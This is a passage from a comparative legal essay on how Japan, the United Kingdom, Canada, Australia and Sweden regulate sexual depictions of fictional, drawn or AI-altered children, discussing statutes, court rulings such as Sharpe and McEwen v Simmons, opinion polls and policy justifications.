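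Since 1 April 2025, Tottori Prefecture's youth ordinance has expressly counted AI-altered sexual images of real young people as child pornography, and it prohibits making or supplying them when the victim is a young person from Tottori. The prefecture has asked the national government to clarify the 1999 Act in the same way. Its *SNSやAI等のデジタル技術を使った青少年の犯罪被害の防止*, a briefing paper on protecting young people from digital crime, describes enforcement under the national law as insufficient. The ordinance does not mention invented children.

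In June 2026 the Nagoya District Court sentenced a former primary school teacher to three and a half years in prison for offences that included possessing AI-generated images of girls. Jiji Press' *Japan Court Recognizes AI-Created Naked Girl Images as Child Porn* describes the ruling as the first to apply the law to possession of such images. The judge found that someone had used an image-editing site to make them from photographs of pupils. The ruling weakens the view that altered images are outside the Act, but a district court's decision does not bind other courts. Takashi Nagase, a lawyer who helped draft government internet policy, had told The Japan Times that generative AI "has blurred the line between real and fake" in a law designed for real children.

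Police handled 123 cases of AI-generated sexual images targeting children in the first half of 2026, compared with 60 in the first half of 2025 and 114 in the whole of that year, according to Jiji Press' *Child Sexual Deepfakes More than Double in Japan in 1st Half* (2026). In 83 of the 123 cases, the suspects were classmates or schoolmates of the victim. These cases involve real victims, so the figures do not show how many wholly fictional images people make or whether those images cause harm. A March 2026 notice from the education ministry, *性的ディープフェイクによる児童生徒の被害・加害防止のための広報啓発資料の活用等について（依頼）* (2026), asked schools to use its prevention materials and likewise defined the problem of sexual deepfakes as the misuse of pictures of actual pupils.

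Even if every court follows the Nagoya decision, prosecutors will still have to prove that the child exists. In Nagoya, the court could trace the images to photographs of pupils. Where investigators find no source picture and cannot identify the child, a possessor may escape conviction even though the child is real.

### Article 175 and public morals

A drawing of an invented child can still be obscene under Article 175 of the Penal Code, Japan's obscenity law. The article punishes distributing or publicly displaying obscene material, or possessing it for sale, with up to two years in prison, a fine of up to 2.5 million yen, or both. It dates from 1907 and is meant to protect public morals rather than the people depicted.

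The Supreme Court set out this aim in 1957, when it upheld convictions over a translation of D.H. Lawrence's *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. It held that the state could limit the constitutional right to free expression for the public welfare, which included preserving a minimum of sexual morality. This reasoning is a fairly pure form of legal moralism. In 1969, in a case about a novel by the Marquis de Sade, the Court accepted that artistic or intellectual content may weaken a work's sexual effect enough that the work is no longer obscene. Artistic merit can therefore help a defendant in Japan, but it is not a separate defence.

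The Supreme Court kept to its earlier position in *平成２９年（あ）第８２９号* (2020), when it upheld the conviction of a manga artist who had distributed a digital scan of part of her own adult body to people who funded or bought her work. It relied on the 1957 and 1969 rulings to find Article 175 constitutional and rejected the argument that "obscene" is too vague. The English version of the judgment, *2017 (A) 829*, concerns how judges should decide whether a work's artistic and intellectual qualities reduce its sexual stimulus.

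The test case for manga began in 2002, when a father complained to a member of parliament about *Misshitsu*, an adult comic his teenage son had been reading. The politician passed the complaint to the police, who arrested the artist, the editor and Motonori Kishi, who ran the publishing company Shobunkan. The artist and the editor accepted fines, but Kishi fought the charge. The Tokyo District Court gave him a suspended one-year prison sentence in 2004. The next year the High Court reduced this to a fine of 1.5 million yen, reasoning that drawings were considerably less obscene than photographs or film of real people. The Supreme Court rejected his final appeal in 2007.

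*Misshitsu* established that a drawing can be obscene, but it did not create a rule about apparent minors. The courts convicted Kishi because the artist had drawn sexual acts so explicitly, and they did not need to decide whether any character was a child.

Publishers had long responded to Article 175 by concealing characters' genitals with bars or blurred patches. Noppe describes a similar system for fan-made comics, in which printers, shops and convention organisers check each work before it goes on sale. They tightened their rules after police arrested a fan artist in 2007 for not covering enough, and the artist was later fined. In Japan, unlike in Canada, a comic about a childlike character can be lawful because the artist covered these details, even though a comic about two adults can be criminal if too much is left uncovered.

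### Tokyo and the "nonexistent youth"

Early in 2010 the Tokyo government, led by Governor Shintaro Ishihara, proposed changing the city's youth ordinance to restrict the sale to children of sexual depictions of a "nonexistent youth". This meant a fictional character whom readers would recognise as under 18 from a stated age, clothing, school year or similar clues. Artists and publishers objected that the definition was vague and could cover ordinary school stories. The city assembly rejected the proposal in June.

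In December the assembly passed a revised version, which dropped the phrase and the test based on a character's age. It applies instead to manga and anime that unjustifiably glorify or exaggerate sexual acts that would be crimes in real life, or sex between close relatives. Ten large publishers responded by boycotting the Tokyo International Anime Fair.

Under the ordinance, when the city designates a book as unhealthy for young people, shops must keep it away from customers under 18, but adults can still buy it and the artist commits no crime by drawing it. The ordinance mainly affects books on the general shelves, since publishers already label most pornographic manga as adults-only.

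Such a restriction can still influence what publishers print, because a book confined to the adult section loses many readers and is sold in fewer shops. Noppe writes that in 2014 a publisher cancelled a new manga by an assistant on *Attack on Titan* because it feared trouble under the ordinance. This is a real burden, though much smaller than a prison sentence. The ordinance also has a clearer justification than a ban would, because it limits what children see without forbidding the material to adults.

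### The argument inside Japan

The modern dispute began in 1989, when police arrested a serial killer of young girls and found a large collection of videos and comics in his home. Newspapers criticized manga fans in general, and police seized thousands of fan comics from shops in Tokyo. The case persuaded many people that the comics were dangerous, but one killer's collection cannot establish that, since very many people read similar comics and never hurt anyone.

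Artists and publishers have reason to distrust the state, which used censorship laws before and during the Second World War to suppress criticism of militarism. Article 175 survives from that period. Noppe argues that prosecutors apply it so rarely and inconsistently that the people they charge are usually surprised. Artists fear that a ban on apparent minors would be just as unpredictable. During the debate over the 2014 amendment, critics asked whether a bathing scene in *Doraemon*, a children's series that almost every Japanese reader knows, would count as child pornography. A carefully written law could exclude the scene, but the example shows how much would depend on the drafting.

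Civil-liberties lawyers argue that a law meant to protect children should focus on real children. The Japan Federation of Bar Associations has opposed extending the law to fictional images, and opponents of a ban also cite falling numbers of sex crimes. Kotaro Ogino of the Uguisu Ribbon Campaign, a free speech group, told Noppe that politicians easily dismiss objections that evidence is lacking once a debate becomes a panic about protecting children.

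Child-protection groups reply that the law defines the victim too narrowly. In 2008 UNICEF's Japanese branch called for a ban on pornographic manga and anime depicting minors, and UN bodies have urged Japan to go further. In *Regulating Lolicon*, a law journal article named after the Japanese term for sexualised drawings of young girls, Takeuchi (2015) argues that Japan's treaty commitments require a ban. *An Analysis of the Japanese viewpoint on regulatory policy*, a study of how Parliament amended the law in 2014, asserts that Japanese comics, animation and games have frequently influenced sexual crimes against children in Japan and abroad.

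Some Japanese feminists argue that a large commercial trade in pictures of sexualised schoolgirls lowers the standing of all girls, and that living among such pictures is itself an injury, whether or not any crime can be traced to a comic. If they are right, the requirement of an existing child is too narrow, because the victims are girls in general. The argument is hard to limit, since it applies equally to advertising and to lawful photographs of young models. Feminists also disagree about the issue. Yukari Fujimoto, a scholar of girls' comics, opposed Tokyo's 2010 proposal, partly because women and girls also draw and read manga about teenage sexuality.

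### What fans say about drawn characters

In *The Ethics of Affect* (2021), the American anthropologist Patrick Galbraith describes his fieldwork in Akihabara, a Tokyo district full of anime and game shops, among men who make and play adult computer games about cute girl characters. He attended their events, talked with them at length and watched how they behaved towards one another.

The men constantly distinguished between the "two-dimensional" world of drawn characters and the "three-dimensional" world of people. They did not describe the characters as substitutes for real girls. Many said they were attracted to the drawn style itself, with its huge eyes and impossible proportions, and that a realistic version would not appeal to them. Galbraith also found that they treated this separation as a moral rule. A fan could enjoy almost anything in fiction, but other fans would condemn him for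 directing the same interest at a real child.

This is good evidence against the assumption that anyone who likes such drawings must want the equivalent photographs. It is much weaker evidence about whether these fans are a danger to children. Men who talk openly with a researcher about their hobby may differ from those who avoid him, and a fan who did want to harm a child would have reason to repeat the accepted rule. Fieldwork can show that a community has a norm, but not how many people break it in private.

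The findings also apply poorly to other kinds of image. If the attraction lies in a drawing's distance from reality, that distance cannot explain an interest in photorealistic fictional images, which people value for looking real. Someone who alters a photograph of a classmate also breaks the fans' own rule.

### Whether the law matches opinion

The best recent evidence of what the Japanese public wants comes from Child Fund Japan, a charity that campaigns for children. Its national survey about generative AI and violations of children's rights, *生成AI（人工知能）と子どもの人権侵害についての国民意識調査* (2026), questioned 1,200 people aged 15 to 79 between 25 January and 7 February 2026. A polling company chose 200 locations across the country, matched the sample to the population by age, sex and region, and sent interviewers to deliver and collect the questionnaires, which is a sounder method than an open online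 poll.

The last question asked when the law should prohibit images, videos and similar content containing sexual depictions of children. Respondents could choose one answer.

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Prohibit all of it, whether or not the child exists | 59.3% |
| Also prohibit altered or composite content using an existing child's face or body | 18.6% |
| Prohibit only content with sexual depictions of existing children, "as under current law" | 10.3% |

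The remaining 11.8% chose none of these three answers. Some 66.8% of women favoured a complete ban, compared with 51.6% of men, and support for a ban generally rose with age. About a fifth of men in their twenties or younger, and about a fifth of men in their forties, preferred the current law.

Taken at face value, the answers suggest that the law matches what about one person in ten wants, but the way the question was asked makes that conclusion less secure. The question did not mention manga, anime or drawings, and it followed several others about AI-generated sexual images, so many respondents may have had fake photographs in mind. It also did not ask whether a ban should cover private possession or only sale, or whether offenders should go to prison. The label on the third answer is doubtful too, because the courts have already applied the current law to some altered images.

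Other evidence suggests that a majority would remain if the question were better worded. In a 2007 poll by the government's Cabinet Office, 86.5% of respondents said or leaned towards saying that the law should regulate sexual depictions of children who do not exist, such as those in manga and pictures. "Regulate" could mean an age limit like Tokyo's, so that result does not show support for prison sentences either. Together, the two polls make it likely that most Japanese people want tighter rules on fictional images than the country has, but they do not show how many would want to punish an adult for keeping a comic at home.

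Child Fund Japan asks for less than most of its respondents do. It recommends changing the law to set a new standard for what counts as depicting an existing child, for example one that includes images using only part of a child's face or body. In answer to another question, 62.0% of respondents agreed that a real face or part of a real body should be enough. The charity does not propose extending the Act to children who do not exist.

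### The revision of the AI law

Japan's AI law, passed in May 2025, mainly promotes the technology and creates no offence involving sexual images. During the parliamentary debate, legislator Toshiko Takeya asked whether the law contained measures against AI-generated child pornography. Minister Minoru Kiuchi replied that the authorities would rely on existing criminal laws and could use the AI law to investigate difficult cases and give guidance. Kokkai Marugoto Navi's *性的ディープフェイクへAI法でどう対応するか*, a guide to the parliamentary record, reproduces the exchange.

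The government is now preparing to add penalties to that law, but to address other dangers. A working group's outline of 18 November 2026 focuses on powerful AI systems that could contribute to cyberattacks or to terrorism using weapons such as chemical or nuclear ones, or that behave unexpectedly and cause serious disruption. Providers would have to take safety measures and report serious harm, but would face penalties only for defying the government's requests or orders. The outline leaves problems in other fields to existing laws and guidelines, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026).

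On 27 November a government panel outlined the bill itself, and Jiji Press' *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026) likewise describes duties to prevent cyberattacks. Neither account mentions sexual images, whether of real or invented children. The government has not yet submitted the bill to Parliament, which could still amend it. As outlined, the bill would not change what artists may draw, publishers may sell or readers may keep.

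## The United Kingdom, Canada and Australia: a depicted child is enough

In Tokyo, a person can lawfully buy an explicit comic about a childlike character, but carrying it to London, Toronto or Sydney can be a crime. Prosecutors there don't have to show that there was a real victim or that the image is realistic.

Prosecutors in these three countries also face weaker constitutional limits than American prosecutors do. *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive In Britain* (Gullon-Scott, 2026) points out that the constitutional rules behind the *Anderegg* decision have no real counterpart in the United Kingdom. British judges can declare that an Act of Parliament conflicts with human rights but cannot strike it down. Australia has no national bill of rights. Canadian judges can strike laws down, and two courts had rejected the ban on possession before the Supreme Court restored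 it in 2001.

All three countries need some way to protect serious work. In England, the main protection is that the law covers only pornographic images. Canada defines the prohibited material more broadly but excuses some makers and purposes. In Australia, protection depends almost entirely on whether reasonable people would find the material offensive.

### Two British laws

The Protection of Children Act 1978 at first covered only photographs. Parliament added pseudo-photographs in 1994, when computers were making it easier to combine and alter pictures. Taking, making, distributing or showing an indecent photograph or pseudo-photograph of a child carries up to ten years in prison, and possessing one carries up to five under a separate 1988 act. Jurors decide whether an image is indecent by applying ordinary standards of propriety. The prosecution does not have to show that the image is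 obscene or that anyone made it for sexual arousal. A lifelike picture of an invented child comes under this stricter law.

Until April 2010, an adult in England could lawfully keep a sexual drawing of an invented child, although anyone who sold it risked prosecution under the Obscene Publications Act 1959. That act applies to material that tends to "deprave and corrupt" its likely audience. Sections 62 to 65 of the Coroners and Justice Act 2009 made it a crime to keep the drawing as well, if it is a "prohibited image of a child". The prosecution must prove that the accused possessed an image that meets four conditions:

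- It shows a child, real or imaginary, and is not an indecent photograph or pseudo-photograph.
- It is pornographic, which means that one must reasonably assume someone produced it solely or principally for sexual arousal.
- It focuses solely or principally on parts of a child's body that section 62 names, or it shows one of the sexual acts that the section lists.
- It is grossly offensive, disgusting or otherwise obscene.

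A medical illustration may focus on the body parts that section 62 names, but nobody would assume that it was made for arousal. A savage cartoon about a convicted abuser may be disgusting and show a listed act, but its likely purpose is to shock. If the accused kept an image as part of a series, such as the pages of a comic, jurors consider it in that context. Someone who owns a whole book therefore has a better argument that its images were not made for arousal than someone who kept only three panels from it.

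The "predominant impression" test judges age by what the image itself conveys. A speech balloon inside the panel may therefore affect the result, but a notice on the cover that all characters are adults probably carries little weight.

Section 63 excludes films and videos that the British Board of Film Classification has passed. The exclusion does not cover an extracted scene if it is reasonable to assume that someone extracted it for sexual arousal. No official body classifies printed comics, so a comic does not get this exclusion even when its animated adaptation does.

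Section 64 gives the accused a defence if they had a legitimate reason for possessing the image, if they had not seen it and had no cause to suspect what it was, or if they received it unasked and did not keep it for an unreasonable time. A prosecution cannot begin without the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions. The offence carries a maximum sentence of three years and covers only possession, so prosecutors still need the 1959 act to charge someone with selling such images.

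The offence applies in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. Scotland has its own laws against indecent photographs and pseudo-photographs of children and against publishing obscene material, but it has no equivalent offence of possessing a drawing.

### The Hoque case

In 2012 police seized a computer belonging to Robul Hoque, of Middlesbrough, and found 288 still and 99 moving images in the style of Japanese cartoons, none of which showed a real person. He admitted ten counts of possessing prohibited images, and in October 2014 a judge at Teesside Crown Court sentenced him to nine months in prison, suspended for two years. His barrister said the case should be a warning to every fan of manga and anime.

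Hoque had already been convicted in 2008 of making computer-generated pictures of fictional children that counted as pseudo-photographs. He had therefore broken both British laws, though neither case showed that he possessed an image of a real child.

The judge told Hoque that the more often people portray sexual activity with children, the more the ill-disposed may think it acceptable. Nobody in court had to prove this claim about effects. Because Hoque pleaded guilty, no jury applied the four conditions to his pictures. Other collectors therefore learned that the police would act on cartoons alone, but not which cartoons were illegal.

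### Adults who pose as children

British law was long unclear about pornography in which an adult performer plays a child. According to the Ministry of Justice's guidance page *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), England and Wales now ban possessing or publishing pornography that explicitly and realistically shows sexual activity in which someone is, or pretends to be, under 16. Age is judged by what a reasonable person would think. The maximum sentence is three years in prison for possession and five for publication. Powell, in *MOJ circular*, reports the ministry's notice that the offence is in force, and the guidance gives the starting date as 6 November 2026.

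The ban covers only people who appear real, so it doesn't change the law on drawings. It also applies only to portrayals of under-16s, although the 1978 and 2009 acts treat everyone under 18 as a child. It therefore doesn't cover an adult performer who pretends to be 17.

### The offence of making or keeping an image-generator

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also creates an offence aimed at software. A "CSA (child sexual abuse) image-generator" is anything made or adapted for creating CSA images, including a program, electronic information or a service. A person who makes, adapts, possesses, supplies or offers to supply one can receive up to five years in prison. Under section 72, which covers England and Wales, the accused has a defence if they prove that they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was. This defence is not available to the person who made or adapted it.

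In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, "CSA image" includes pseudo-photographs and the prohibited images of the 2009 act. In Scotland, it includes only photographs and pseudo-photographs. Someone who adapts a program solely to produce prohibited cartoons would therefore commit the offence in Cardiff or Belfast but not in Glasgow. The definitions differ because Scotland never made it a crime to possess the cartoons.

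The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet (2026) does not mention this difference. It defends the offence on the grounds that offenders adapt ordinary AI models to produce lifelike abuse images, often by training them on real abuse pictures or on a particular child's face, and then sell the results. It says the offence is not meant to punish developers whose general-purpose models other people misuse. These are good reasons to punish people who adapt software to make photorealistic images, but they give little support for including cartoons, which need not resemble anyone. In England, a program made only for cartoons would carry a higher maximum sentence than the cartoons themselves. The best justification for that is that one program can produce thousands of images for many users.

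Sources conflict on whether the offence has started. In May 2026, the law firm Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026) said the whole act would take effect on 29 June, but after that date the law firm DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) reported that only some provisions had begun. Section 255 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* supports DWF's account, because it starts the offence in England and Wales only when a UK minister makes regulations. Scottish ministers and Northern Ireland's Department of Justice must separately bring their own versions into force.

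In late August the official text still marked all three versions "prospective", meaning not yet in force. The Ministry of Justice's November notice lists sections 104, 105, 107 and 137 as newly in force, but not section 72, so the generator offence had probably not begun by then. Some of the confusion may come from section 99, *Purported intimate image generators*, a separate offence about tools for making fake sexual images of real people. DWF says the June changes covered those tools.

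### Canada's wide definition

Canada's Parliament passed section 163.1 of the Criminal Code in 1993. It covers any visual representation that shows a person who "is or is depicted as being" under 18 and engaged in explicit sexual activity. It also covers images whose dominant characteristic is the depiction, for a sexual purpose, of certain parts of a young person's body. For images of explicit sexual activity, the prosecution does not have to prove that the image is obscene or that anyone made it for arousal.

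Police soon used the law against an artist. In December 1993, Toronto officers seized five paintings and 35 drawings by Eli Langer from a gallery. Prosecutors dropped the charges against him but asked a court to order the works forfeited. In 1995 an Ontario judge upheld the law but returned the works, which the state had held for more than a year. The judge found that they had artistic merit and that Langer had not set out to celebrate abuse.

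The Supreme Court of Canada considered the law in *R. v. Sharpe* (2001). Customs officers and police had seized stories and photographs from John Robin Sharpe, who argued that the ban on possession violated freedom of expression. The trial judge and the British Columbia Court of Appeal agreed with him. The government accepted that the ban limited expression, so the Supreme Court had to decide whether the limit was justified.

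### Why imaginary people count in Canada

Chief Justice Beverley McLachlin, writing for six of the nine judges, held that "person" in the law's definition includes "both actual and imaginary human beings" when applied to images. If the word had meant only a living human being, the definition would not have covered invented characters.

Her main reason was that Parliament wanted the law to prevent harm to children, including harm that begins after an image is made. The evidence suggested that explicit material could be dangerous whether or not it showed an actual child. She added that technology had made it hard to tell a real person from a computer creation.

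The second reason supports banning only photorealistic images, since nobody mistakes a cartoon for a photograph. The case for banning cartoons too therefore depends on their effect on the people who see them.

### A reasoned apprehension of harm

Under Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms, a government that limits expression must show that it has a pressing aim and that the limit is rationally connected to that aim and goes no further than reasonably necessary. It must also show that the benefits outweigh the harm to freedom. Sharpe argued that the government could not meet this test without scientific proof that possession leads to abuse.

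McLachlin required only a "reasoned apprehension of harm". Parliament needs a sensible basis in evidence and experience for expecting harm, but it may act while experts disagree. In *Free Speech Coalition* the following year, the US Supreme Court required a much stronger and more direct link to abuse.

She found that the material could distort some viewers' thinking until abuse seemed normal to them, but admitted that the evidence connecting such distortions to actual offences was not strong. Some offenders used the material to stimulate fantasies that led them to offend, although other evidence suggested it might give some people a substitute for offending. Offenders also used images to persuade children that sexual contact with adults was normal. When an image showed a real child, making it involved abuse, and buyers kept the market for such images going.

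The last point does not apply to a drawing of an invented child. The grooming point does, but it concerns how someone uses a picture rather than the effects of possessing it. McLachlin assessed the ban as a whole and did not ask whether the government could have justified a law that covered only drawings. The decision is therefore weaker authority on drawings than its result suggests.

Three judges would have upheld the ban without exceptions. In their view, sexual images of children harm all children by presenting them as objects for adults' use, whether or not a viewer goes on to offend.

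### The two private-use exceptions

The majority found that the ban went too far in two situations, and it read exceptions for them into the law.

The first exception protects a written work or picture that the accused created alone, keeps alone and intends only for personal use. McLachlin had in mind diaries and private drawings. Punishing someone for a sketch that nobody else will see comes close to punishing thought, and the risk to children is small. The exception covers making the work as well as keeping it, but ends if the creator shows it to anyone else.

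The second exception covers visual recordings that the accused made or appears in, provided they show only lawful sexual activity and the accused keeps them for private use. A teenage couple who both consent to recording themselves can rely on it. The exception has little relevance to fictional images.

Canada's first exception covers only work made by the person who keeps it, whereas *Stanley* protects Americans who keep other people's work. Someone in Canada who downloads such a drawing therefore commits a crime even if they never show it to anyone.

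The Supreme Court sent Sharpe back for trial. In 2002, the judge convicted him over photographs of real boys and acquitted him over his stories, partly because they had artistic merit.

### The artistic defence

The 1993 law had a defence for works with "artistic merit", which McLachlin read generously in *Sharpe*. Any artistic value that a court could establish objectively, however small, was enough, and the work did not have to meet community standards of decency. Judges could consider the artist's intentions, the form of the work, its links to artistic traditions and the opinions of experts. Once the accused had pointed to evidence of merit, the prosecution had to disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

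Sharpe's acquittal over the stories angered many politicians, and in 2005 Parliament replaced the defence. The accused must now have a "legitimate purpose" related to art, education, science, medicine or the administration of justice, and the act must not pose an "undue risk of harm" to people under 18. Because the defence now depends on what the accused did with the work, rather than on its quality, a curator who exhibits a drawing may have a defence that a collector of the same drawing lacks.

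The Supreme Court explained the new wording in *R. v. Katigbak* (2011). A reasonable person must be able to see a connection between what the accused did and the purpose they claim. An undue risk is a significant risk of objectively ascertainable physical or psychological harm. This interpretation makes it difficult to convict an artist just because jurors find the work distasteful, although the defence is narrower than it was in 2001.

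The Canadian Parliament's change of terminology in October 2025 did not alter the definition or the defence. The same month, in *Quebec (Attorney General) v. Senneville*, the Supreme Court struck down the one-year minimum sentence for possessing or accessing the material, because it could be grossly excessive for people who commit less serious forms of the offence.

Canadian authorities apply the law to cartoons. In 2005 an Edmonton man, Gordon Chin, received an eighteen-month conditional sentence, served in the community, for importing manga. In 2010 border officers in Ottawa arrested Ryan Matheson, an American visitor, over comic images on his laptop. Prosecutors withdrew the criminal charges in 2012, after he had faced the prospect of prison for nearly two years.

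### The Australian test of offensiveness

Australia's federal Criminal Code defines child abuse material to include a depiction of "a person, or a representation of a person", who is or appears to be under 18 and who is or appears to be in a sexual pose or engaged in sexual activity. The depiction must also be one that reasonable persons would regard as offensive in all the circumstances. Courts applying this test must consider the standards of morality, decency and propriety that reasonable adults generally accept; any literary, artistic or educational merit; and the general character of the material, such as whether it is medical or legal.

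Under Australian federal law, artistic merit is one factor in deciding whether the material is illegal, but there is no separate defence for art. The federal defences include law enforcement and research approved by a minister. A person who uses the internet or a phone service to access, send or possess the material can receive up to 15 years in prison. Federal law also covers the post and imports, while state law covers a picture that the artist keeps at home. New South Wales uses a similar test of offensiveness but defines a child as someone under 16.

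The leading decision on cartoons is *McEwen v Simmons* (2008). A magistrate had convicted Alan McEwen under state and federal law over sexual cartoons based on the child characters in *The Simpsons*, and had fined him A$3,000. McEwen appealed to the New South Wales Supreme Court, arguing that the characters were not persons. They are fictional, with yellow skin and four fingers on each hand.

Justice Michael Adams rejected the appeal. He ruled that "person" included "fictional or imaginary characters" (judgment quoted in McLelland, 2013, *Ethical and Legal Issues in Teaching about Japanese Popular Culture*). A figure could differ from a realistic human being in some respects and still depict a person. Adams accepted that the law mainly aimed to stop the abuse of real children, but he reasoned that it also deterred people from making other material, including cartoons, that could fuel demand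 for images of real abuse.

His reading of the statute is reasonable, since people ordinarily call a character in a story a person. His prediction about demand is uncertain, because cartoons might lead some viewers to seek photographs or might satisfy viewers who would otherwise look for them. The ruling leaves magistrates to decide how human a figure must look to count as a person. An elf with pointed ears probably would, but a talking fox is harder to classify.

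McEwen had a history of child abuse offences. In 2009, prosecutors charged a second man, who had no such history, over six doctored pictures of children from *The Simpsons* and *Pokémon*. According to McLelland, the magistrate acknowledged that no actual child had been exploited but said the courts still needed to deter people from viewing or sharing such pictures.

### What governments said in defence of the bans

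The Home Office proposed the British offence in 2007. It argued that offenders kept drawings together with photographs, that they could use drawings to groom children, and that the images might reinforce a sexual interest in children. But in a passage McLelland quotes, it conceded that it knew of no specific research into whether viewing such fantasy images was linked to offences against children. Parliament passed the law in 2009.

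In 2010, a New South Wales government working party reviewed the *McEwen* ruling and concluded that it had no unintended consequences. The working party relied heavily on a submission from the Public Defender, which argued that exploitative behaviour "may be normalised" if the law allowed such cartoons. According to McLelland, the working party offered no evidence that the cartoons were dangerous. The same year, the state also abolished its separate defence of artistic purpose and made artistic merit one factor in the test of offensiveness.

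Of the three governments, only Canada's had to defend its reasons in a court that could strike down the law. It called expert witnesses, whom Sharpe's lawyers could cross-examine. The evidence was mixed, and much of it concerned images of real children, but it was better than anything British or Australian ministers had to produce to justify their laws on cartoons.

The grooming argument is the strongest one the governments gave for banning drawings, because it does not depend on a theory about how pictures affect the people who enjoy them. An adult who shows a child a cartoon to make abuse look normal is doing something plainly dangerous. But a law against showing such pictures to children would address that conduct directly. To justify banning possession as well, a government has to argue that police need to act before a possessor approaches a child.

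### The objections of artists and scholars

When the British bill was before Parliament, comics creators campaigned against it through the Comic Book Alliance because they feared its loose wording would cover serious graphic novels. Maria Eagle, a justice minister, had already said that the government was not trying to criminalise art or pornographic cartoons in general. The requirement that an image be both pornographic and obscene largely fulfils that assurance for books with serious content, but it does not protect people who make openly erotic comics.

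Mark McLelland, a scholar of Japanese popular culture who taught at the University of Wollongong in New South Wales, objected to these laws. He pointed to the lack of evidence that the cartoons cause harm, and he agreed with legal scholars who regard the laws as based on morality. One of them, the Canadian Bruce Ryder, argued that the criminal law should not cover expression produced without harming anyone.

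McLelland also thought legislators had misunderstood who owns such pictures. He taught classes about Boys Love, a genre of romantic and often sexually explicit comics about male couples, some of whom look under age. Women write most of these comics, and women and girls read them. Each year his students were disturbed to learn that child pornography law could apply to the comics. McLelland called the prosecutions somewhat arbitrary and cruel because so many people own similar pictures and police charge so few of the owners.

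His own work suffered too. A federal offence introduced in 2010 could cover describing how to find illegal material, so he had to be careful about what he told a class. Australian customs officers stopped art books that one of his doctoral students had ordered from Japan for a thesis, and the student went through a long, expensive procedure to get access to them.

Supporters of the bans can answer much of this. A lack of research does not show that the pictures are harmless, and a government that waited for proof could leave children at risk. The *Sharpe* standard exists for cases where proof is lacking. Most fans also face little risk of prosecution, because police usually find cartoons while looking for something else. The evidence for McLelland's wider claims is also thin, consisting mainly of a few cases and the experiences of his students and colleagues.

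These replies justify some penalties better than others. A reasoned guess about harm may be enough to justify keeping a comic out of shops or away from children, but it is a weak basis for imprisoning someone for ten or fifteen years over a drawing they have shown to nobody. Rare enforcement does not solve this problem. If police ignore most owners, each reader still has to guess whether police will pursue them, and a cautious university or publisher will avoid the subject.

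British law best addresses McLelland's complaint about ordinary readers. He quotes Maureen Johnson, a legal scholar, who warned that young men could get criminal records for passing around cartoons "as 'a bit of a laugh'". In England, a picture plainly drawn as a joke would probably not meet the requirement that the image be pornographic. In Canada, the joke would be no defence if the picture showed a child in explicit sexual activity, unless the accused could connect the picture to art or another listed purpose. In Australia, the outcome would depend on how offensive the court found the picture.

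### A survivor's comic in three countries

Suppose a 40-year-old woman draws a comic about the sexual abuse she suffered at age nine. Most of its 200 pages are about her family, the trial and her recovery, but four panels show the abuse clearly enough to count as explicit sexual activity. She draws it on paper at home, scans the pages and emails them to a publisher, who sells the book in all three countries.

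The four panels show a child and may well include an act on England's statutory list. Jurors might also find them disgusting, since the artist wants readers to feel disgust. But nobody could reasonably assume that she drew them mainly for sexual arousal, especially when the other pages are considered, so the panels are not prohibited images under English law and she needs no defence.

If her abuser took photographs and she traced a panel from one of them, the tracing could count as an indecent photograph under the 1978 act, and the pornography condition would then no longer protect her. The act's defence of having a legitimate reason covers showing or distributing such an image, but not making one. A prosecutor would have strong reasons not to charge her, but she would depend on that prosecutor's judgement.

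In Canada, by contrast, the four panels meet the definition as soon as she draws them, because they show a person under 18 in explicit sexual activity. Her reasons do not matter at that stage. The first *Sharpe* exception protects her while she works alone and intends to keep the pages to herself, but not once she decides to publish. She then relies on the defence of a legitimate artistic purpose, and perhaps an educational one. She should succeed, since a book that shows abuse as a terrible wrong is unlikely to create a significant risk to children. Langer's case supports this conclusion, but it also shows that police can seize the pictures first and leave the artist to argue about their value later.

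In Australia, state law covers her paper originals, and the federal offences become relevant when she emails the scans. The panels show a person who appears to be under 18 engaged in sexual activity, so the case depends on whether reasonable adults would find the depiction offensive in all the circumstances. Her purpose, the seriousness of the book and how she has drawn the scenes all count in her favour. She would probably win, but if a court decided that the panels were offensive despite their merit, she would have no artistic defence. In New South Wales, the publisher could reduce the risk by having the book officially classified, because state law provides a defence for classified material unless it was refused classification.

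Suppose a stranger in each country copies the four panels, discards the rest of the book and keeps the copies in a folder of sexual drawings of children. An English jury would consider the panels as he kept them, without the discarded pages, and his best defence would be that the survivor did not draw them for arousal. In Canada, he could not use the private-use exception, because he did not create the pictures, and he would struggle to connect his folder with art. An Australian court could take the folder into account when deciding whether the material is offensive. He could therefore be convicted in Canada or Australia for keeping drawings that the survivor may lawfully publish.

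## Photorealistic and AI-generated images of children who do not exist

In Sweden, a person who keeps an abuse survivor's drawings would probably commit no crime if the style is obviously unreal. He probably would if he used AI to make them look like photographs. In several countries, legality depends on how realistic the image is, rather than on whether the child exists or how old the figure looks. Their courts developed this test in cases about manga, where everyone agreed that the children were invented. With an AI-generated image, the police and the person who downloaded it may not know whether the child is real.

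### Thirty-nine drawings in Stockholm

A Swedish manga translator kept a large number of Japanese comic images on his computer. A district court convicted him of a minor offence of child pornography over 51 of them, and an appeal court upheld the conviction for 39. The Supreme Court acquitted him in June 2012 (Högsta domstolen, *Mål nr B 990-11*).

The statute seemed to favor the prosecution. It banned possessing pornographic pictures of children, and according to its official preparatory papers, the ban could extend even to unrealistic drawings. It also exempted drawings that people make themselves and do not mean to show anyone, an exception that would be pointless if the ban did not cover drawings. The judges, who according to Anime News Network (2012) viewed the pictures on large screens in the courtroom, agreed with the prosecutor that they were pornographic and that the figures were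 children.

The translator won because Sweden's constitution protects the freedom to receive information as well as the freedom to express it, and allows limits on these freedoms only as far as their purpose requires. The court therefore examined Parliament's reasons for the ban. Parliament had wanted to protect children from abuse in the making of pictures, to stop adults from using pictures to lure children into sexual acts, and to spare children in general the insult of being depicted in this way. It had also thought that an artist might have drawn a real child.

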